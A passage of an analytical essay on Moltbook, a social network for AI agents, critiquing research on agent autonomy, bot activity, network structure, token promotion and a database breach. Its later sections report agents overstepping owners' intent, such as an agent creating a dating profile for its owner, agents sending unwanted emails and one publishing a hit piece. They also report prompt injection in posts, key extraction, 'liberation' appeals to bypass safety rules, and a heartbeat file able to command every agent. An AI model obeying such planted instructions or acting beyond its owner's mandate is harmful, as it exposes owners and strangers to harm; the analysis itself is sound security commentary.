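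The method can also miss agents that run unattended. A heartbeat only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. If an agent checks the site every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*) in the long run. An agent that posts at half its checks scores about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to count as autonomous.

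A regular posting rhythm also doesn't show that the ideas were the agent's. An owner can write a persona that dictates the subject and leave the timer running, or schedule posts written by hand. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour heartbeat allows only about six checks a day. Posting twice at each check would have made the gaps between their posts irregular, so many of them must have been running on a faster timer. That timer could still be a heartbeat, since Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every 30 minutes, but it could equally belong to a spam script.

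Most agents posted too rarely for this to apply. The revised version leaves 82% of them unclassified, so agents with a regular rhythm make up less than 3% of all that posted.

### The shutdown as a test of the method

Moltbook went offline around the start of February after researchers found a security hole, and came back on 3 February with every agent's access key reset. Li treats this as a natural experiment. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people who were actively prompting their agents noticed the reset and reconnected first, while owners who had left a timer running took longer.

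The shutdown could have produced much of this result even if human involvement did not differ. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, but its record has ten gaps of four hours and one of 48 because the site was down. The mean gap is 8 hours, the standard deviation is about 12.6, and the coefficient of variation is 1.58. A perfectly regular agent therefore counts as human-influenced because it posted on both sides of the shutdown. Li mentions no correction for this when describing the calculation. Agents that returned within six hours were probably more likely than others to have posted on both sides, so many of them would have had irregular records regardless of who was prompting them.

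In the revised version, Li also reports that 47.9% of agents were autonomous from 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li attributes the increase to agents on a heartbeat coming back first, since they needed no manual reconfiguration. But Li still uses the 87.7% figure in the same paper to argue that human-operated agents came back first.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li gives it as 44 hours, but the listed start and end times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date given elsewhere in the paper, would fit the 44 hours. Li also counts 101 comments by four very active accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly down whichever start date is right.

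In the first version, other signs of human involvement supported the classification. For example, agents with irregular timing were more likely to belong to Twitter accounts with no followers, and their posts were more promotional. Neither pattern was statistically detectable in the revision, which used a cruder measure of content. The method is a reasonable way to find agents on a strict timer, but not yet to estimate how much of Moltbook humans were steering.

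### Real agents and human theatre

The posts that made Moltbook famous were about AI consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, hostility to humans and secret languages. Li looked for the first post on each of these subjects, the first on cryptocurrency and the first to use the phrase "my human". None of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three came from agents with irregular timing, one from an agent in the middle group, and two from agents that had posted too little to classify.

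This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because clearly autonomous agents were a minority. If 26.5% of agents were autonomous, the chance that four picked at random would include no autonomous agents is about 29% (0.735⁴). With the revised share of 15.3%, the chance is over half. Li's keywords for consciousness also included "existence" and "awareness", and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which may not have been a claim to be conscious.

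Tracing individual posts gives better evidence that people staged some of them. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that researchers attributed one dramatic viral post to a person who had used the security hole to post as an agent. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several popular screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

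The blogger Scott Alexander made the best early case that agents were really talking to each other. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he describes asking his own agent to take part and getting comments much like everyone else's. Comments were also arriving too quickly for people to have typed them all. Some of the agents' stories checked out. When other agents doubted one agent's story about its past, it replied that its human had confirmed the story on Reddit, and Alexander found the comment, posted eight months earlier. (He was baffled about how the agent could have remembered this.)

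He expected human prompts to range from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to copy word for word, and warned that any particularly interesting post might have started with a human.

That warning largely reconciles the two views. Suppose people dictated only 5% of posts, but a dictated post was 20 times as likely to go viral because its author was trying to impress other people. Out of 1,000 posts, the 50 dictated ones would produce as many viral hits as 1,000 ordinary ones, slightly more than the 950 ordinary posts would produce. People would then have dictated just over half of the viral posts, even though agents wrote 95% of all posts. Alexander could therefore be right about the typical post even if the sceptics were right about the ones shared as screenshots.

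Crustafarianism shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent acted on its own in a particular case. Alexander reports that the owner of the agent behind its submolt claimed the agent started the religion "while I slept". Li classes the founding agent's timing as very irregular and thinks the announcement, which offered 63 "Prophet seats", reads like human comedy. It would help to know where the owner lives, because the announcement appeared at 20:40 Universal Time, which is early afternoon in California and before dawn in Tokyo. The agent's logs would help more. Outsiders had such logs for the AI Village's Christmas emails and could establish within a day that no person had approved the message.

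The lesson about human steering held, although some researchers again ignored it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having "no human users in the interaction loop", much as the Chirper studies described Chirper. Moltbook's viral posts were more like Truth Terminal's. Truth Terminal's creator chose among one model's drafts, while the people sharing Moltbook screenshots chose among thousands of agents' posts. In both cases, anyone who saw only the selected posts would have got a misleading impression of what the models usually write.

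### 1.6 million agents and 17,000 owners

In the first week of February, Moltbook showed more than 1.6 million registered agents, but researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, according to Fortune (2026). The average of about 94 agents per owner doesn't describe a typical owner, because a few people registered agents in bulk. Neowin reports that one researcher's agent registered 500,000 accounts. Without those, the average falls to about 65.

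The average number of agents per owner falls to about 1.2 if silent accounts are excluded. The 22,020 agents that had posted by 5 February, about 1.4% of those registered, belonged to 18,651 Twitter accounts. This is slightly more owners than Wiz found, perhaps because Li's data covered a few more days. Moltbook in its first week was therefore closer to a forum of 20,000 agents with almost as many owners than to either 1.6 million independent agents or a few people controlling 94 agents each.

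Some of those owners may still have been the same person. About 31% of the owner accounts had no followers, as one would expect of accounts made for the purpose. About 31% of the posting agents had names that followed the same pattern as at least two others, and the largest group sharing a pattern had 167 agents. Names are only a hint, though, since strangers could easily choose similar names based on "Gpt".

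Activity was uneven even among the agents that did post. Four accounts wrote 131,399 (32%) of the 405,707 comments that Li collected up to 5 February, and wrote nearly all of theirs on that day. Li's revision gives a total of 3.86 million comments for Moltbook's first fourteen days, and the four accounts wrote only 3.4% of them. When two of the four commented on the same post, the second usually followed within seconds, which suggests a script. Comments were even more concentrated on ClawPrint, where one agent wrote almost all of them.

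The earlier lesson about averages held, and it applied even more to registrations than to comments. Chirper had limited each person to ten agents, but Moltbook set no effective limit at first, and its headline registration count mostly reflected how easy it was to register.

### Replies, repetition and abuse

Moltbook and Chirper had surprisingly similar amounts of activity per agent, but their agents interacted in different ways.

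De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. De Marzo had earlier led the experiment in which agents' names biased a simulated network. The three researchers found that activity and popularity had heavy tails, as on human sites, and that attention to a post faded over time much as it does among humans. Unlike in human behaviour, the relationship between a post's upvotes and the size of its discussion was sublinear, meaning that one grew less than in proportion to the other.

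| | Chirper | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | About 4 | Almost 5 |
| Posts and comments per agent | About 118 | About 124 |
| Ties that went both ways | 42.8% of follows | 1.1% of comment ties |
| Clustering | Below Mastodon's, within Twitter's range | High |
| Where abuse was more common | Under abusive posts | In political and economic discussions |

The most striking difference is the low share of mutual ties. Li counted a tie from one agent to another when the first had commented on the second's post, and found 371 mutual pairs among 68,207 ties. Each pair contains two ties, so about 1.1% of the ties were mutual. Li compares this with 20–30% in human networks and calls it 23 times lower. That comparison exaggerates the contrast if the human figures come from friendships or follows. Following someone back takes one click and lasts until somebody undoes it, while returning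 a comment requires finding something by the other agent to comment on.

The four accounts that commented in bulk would also have created many ties that nobody returned, but they can't explain the whole gap. If they had made 20,000 of the ties, removing those ties would raise the mutual share only to about 1.5%.

Conversations were also shallow. Almost 94% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. The heartbeat probably contributed, because if two agents each wake every four hours, each reply waits about two hours on average. An exchange of ten messages then takes most of a day, and the thread may have dropped out of sight by the end. OpenClaw could also wake an agent immediately when another agent mentioned it, but only 0.8% of first contacts came from mentions, while about 86% came from an agent commenting on a post with fewer than ten upvotes. Chirper's software,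 by contrast, put mentions and followed accounts into each agent's feed.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) offers two interpretations of such results. Moltbook may be a thin imitation of a social network, or agents may have a social life that doesn't depend on long conversations and lasting relationships. The comparison with Chirper suggests a less dramatic explanation, that agents interact more or less as the software encourages them to. An experiment could test this by setting the heartbeat to five minutes for half the agents and checking whether their threads get deeper.

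*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the agent network was highly clustered and that well-connected agents tended to interact with poorly connected ones. In highly clustered human networks, popular people tend to connect to each other instead. Accounts that comment on every new post could produce part of the agent pattern, because they have very many connections and most new posts come from agents with few.

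Clustering also depends on how researchers define a tie. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyses two Moltbook networks, one built from direct comments and one that links agents who take part in the same thread. If ten agents comment on a post and each is tied to the other nine, the thread creates 45 ties and a perfect cluster, even if none of the ten read the others' comments. A difference in clustering between Chirper and Moltbook means little unless researchers built both networks the same way.

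Upvotes were more concentrated than almost anything measured in the earlier cases. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. This may reflect how accounts were registered more than agents' taste, because somebody with thousands of accounts could have cast thousands of votes.

About a third of messages were also copies of viral templates, according to an analysis that Li cites. One group of 118 identical posts offered to trade upvotes and ended with "No more humans". A person skimming the site might have counted those as 118 hostile agents.

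*The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises evidence that agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. Chirper's agents had also drifted from their backstories, possibly because the models were returning to their default subjects. The Moltbook finding makes that explanation more plausible. But Moltbook's agents also changed their content to match what got upvotes, so the site influenced them too.

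Abuse on Moltbook was concentrated in political and economic discussions. Topic might also help explain why abusive comments on Chirper were more common under abusive posts. If political discussions tend to attract both abusive posts and abusive comments, the two will appear together even if neither causes the other.

### Tokens and promotion

A memecoin called MOLT launched alongside Moltbook and rose by more than 1,800% within a day. The rise accelerated after Marc Andreessen, who had sent bitcoin to Truth Terminal in 2024, followed the forum's account.

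Promotion began almost immediately. Li dates the first post about cryptocurrency to 00:42 Universal Time on 29 January, the day after the launch. Strongly promotional posts made up 13% of all posts in the first two days, 21% on 31 January and 28% after the shutdown. Li suggests that people with something to sell had the most reason to reconnect their agents quickly. This makes sense even if the timing evidence for the restart is doubtful.

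The amount of promotion is hard to measure. In the first version, a language model rated about 22% of posts as promotional. The revision used keywords instead, which put the share at 52.5% among posts that didn't follow Moltbook's own suggestions. Some of the increase may be real, but keywords can't distinguish promotional posts from complaints about promotion.

GOAT had shown that people would pay for a token partly because they believed an AI was behind it, and that lesson held on Moltbook. GOAT depended on what a single account said, and people could question its creator. Because MOLT depended on the fame of a whole site, buyers had even less chance of finding out who had written the posts that excited them or which of the owners held the token.

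Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction. An owner who wants to promote or collect a token can tell an agent to do so on a timer. In a group of 156 posts about minting a token called CLAW, 64% came from agents that Li classed as autonomous.

### The exposed database

Moltbook's security failure was much worse than anything in the earlier cases. Schlicht had said that an AI assistant built the site and that he didn't write one line of its code. Neowin explains that the site's database ran without row-level security, the rules that limit which records each visitor can read or change. A key in the site's public code therefore gave outsiders access to the whole database.

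The data Moltbook exposed included 1.5 million agents' access keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of an agent's account and post anything. Fortune reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, found he could also edit any existing post. Moltbook fixed the security flaw after researchers reported it.

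Earlier incidents had been small warnings, each affecting one account. Strangers got Tay to say what they wanted, an AI Village agent tweeted its own password, and a hacker took over Andy Ayrey's X account. On Moltbook, a single mistake exposed every account.

It also damaged the research. Researchers studying Chirper could assume that the account named on a post had made it, even if they didn't know who had prompted the account. They can't assume this for anything posted on Moltbook before the fix. The first posts that Li found on consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency and hostility to humans all date from 28 to 30 January. An outsider could have written any of them, or edited an older post so that it appeared to come first, and a later crawl of the site would not show the difference. Irregular timing could therefore be a sign of an intruder rather than the agent's owner.

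### Agents with their owners' tools

The access keys let outsiders post as an agent on Moltbook, but didn't give them access to the owner's computer. The posts were a more direct danger to owners, because an agent may follow instructions hidden in a post as if they came from its owner, an attack known as prompt injection. Chirper agents read strangers' posts too, but a malicious post could only make them post, follow or search. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, might be able to read its owner's email. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent that had just gained remote control of its owner's Android phone.

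Prompt injection was fairly common on Moltbook: researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found it in 2.6% of the content, according to Li. If an agent reads 20 posts at each visit, the chance that at least one contains an attack is 1 − 0.974^20, or about 41%. After six visits in a day, it is 96%. The chance that the agent obeys an attack may be lower, because many of the attacks may have been too crude to work on a good model. *The Moltbook Files* also cites research on coordinated groups of agents that extracted access keys, and on appeals to "liberation" to get agents to ignore their safety rules.

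Moltbook's heartbeat was a further weakness. It told agents to fetch a file from the site every few hours and follow the instructions in it, so whoever controlled the site could send new orders to every agent that complied. Willison pointed this out and hoped that the owner would never abuse this power and that the site would never be compromised. Chirper's founders also had complete control over their agents, but those agents existed only on Chirper.

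An agent could cause its owner trouble even when nobody attacked it. In February 2026, a computer science student discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had told the agent to explore and join sites for agents, and he said the profile didn't represent him accurately. Like the AI Village's goal of random acts of kindness, his instruction was broad, and the agent carried it out in a way that involved people who hadn't asked for it.

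After its agents sent unwanted emails, the AI Village made them ask before contacting strangers. That rule depended on having one operator, whereas OpenClaw's thousands of owners each decide for themselves. In a November post, Matias (2026), a critic of the Zurich experiment, asked whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common. The post links to a blogger's account of an agent that published a hit piece about them. A request for examples can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that there was no well-known count.

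### Attempts at a safer forum

In February 2026, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle in scrambled text before posting. Models could read the text quickly enough to pass, which people generally couldn't do. But a person could write a post and have a model solve the puzzle, so passing the test shows at most that a model was involved somewhere.

Harper's *Bulletin live* describes a smaller board for agents that addresses more of Moltbook's problems. Each agent proves its identity with a secret signing key that the board never stores, so a leaked database would contain no passwords or keys that let outsiders post as the agents. The board also warns people and agents to treat every post as untrusted data and never as instructions.

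To discourage mass registration, Bulletin makes each new agent solve a computing problem that takes about a million guesses. This would only slightly slow somebody who wanted 500,000 accounts, because a computer that makes ten million guesses a second could solve all the problems in less than 15 hours.

Bulletin discloses on its pages that agents' descriptions of themselves, including which model they run on, are self-reported. When it has checked an agent's host, it records who runs the agent but does not guarantee how the agent will behave.
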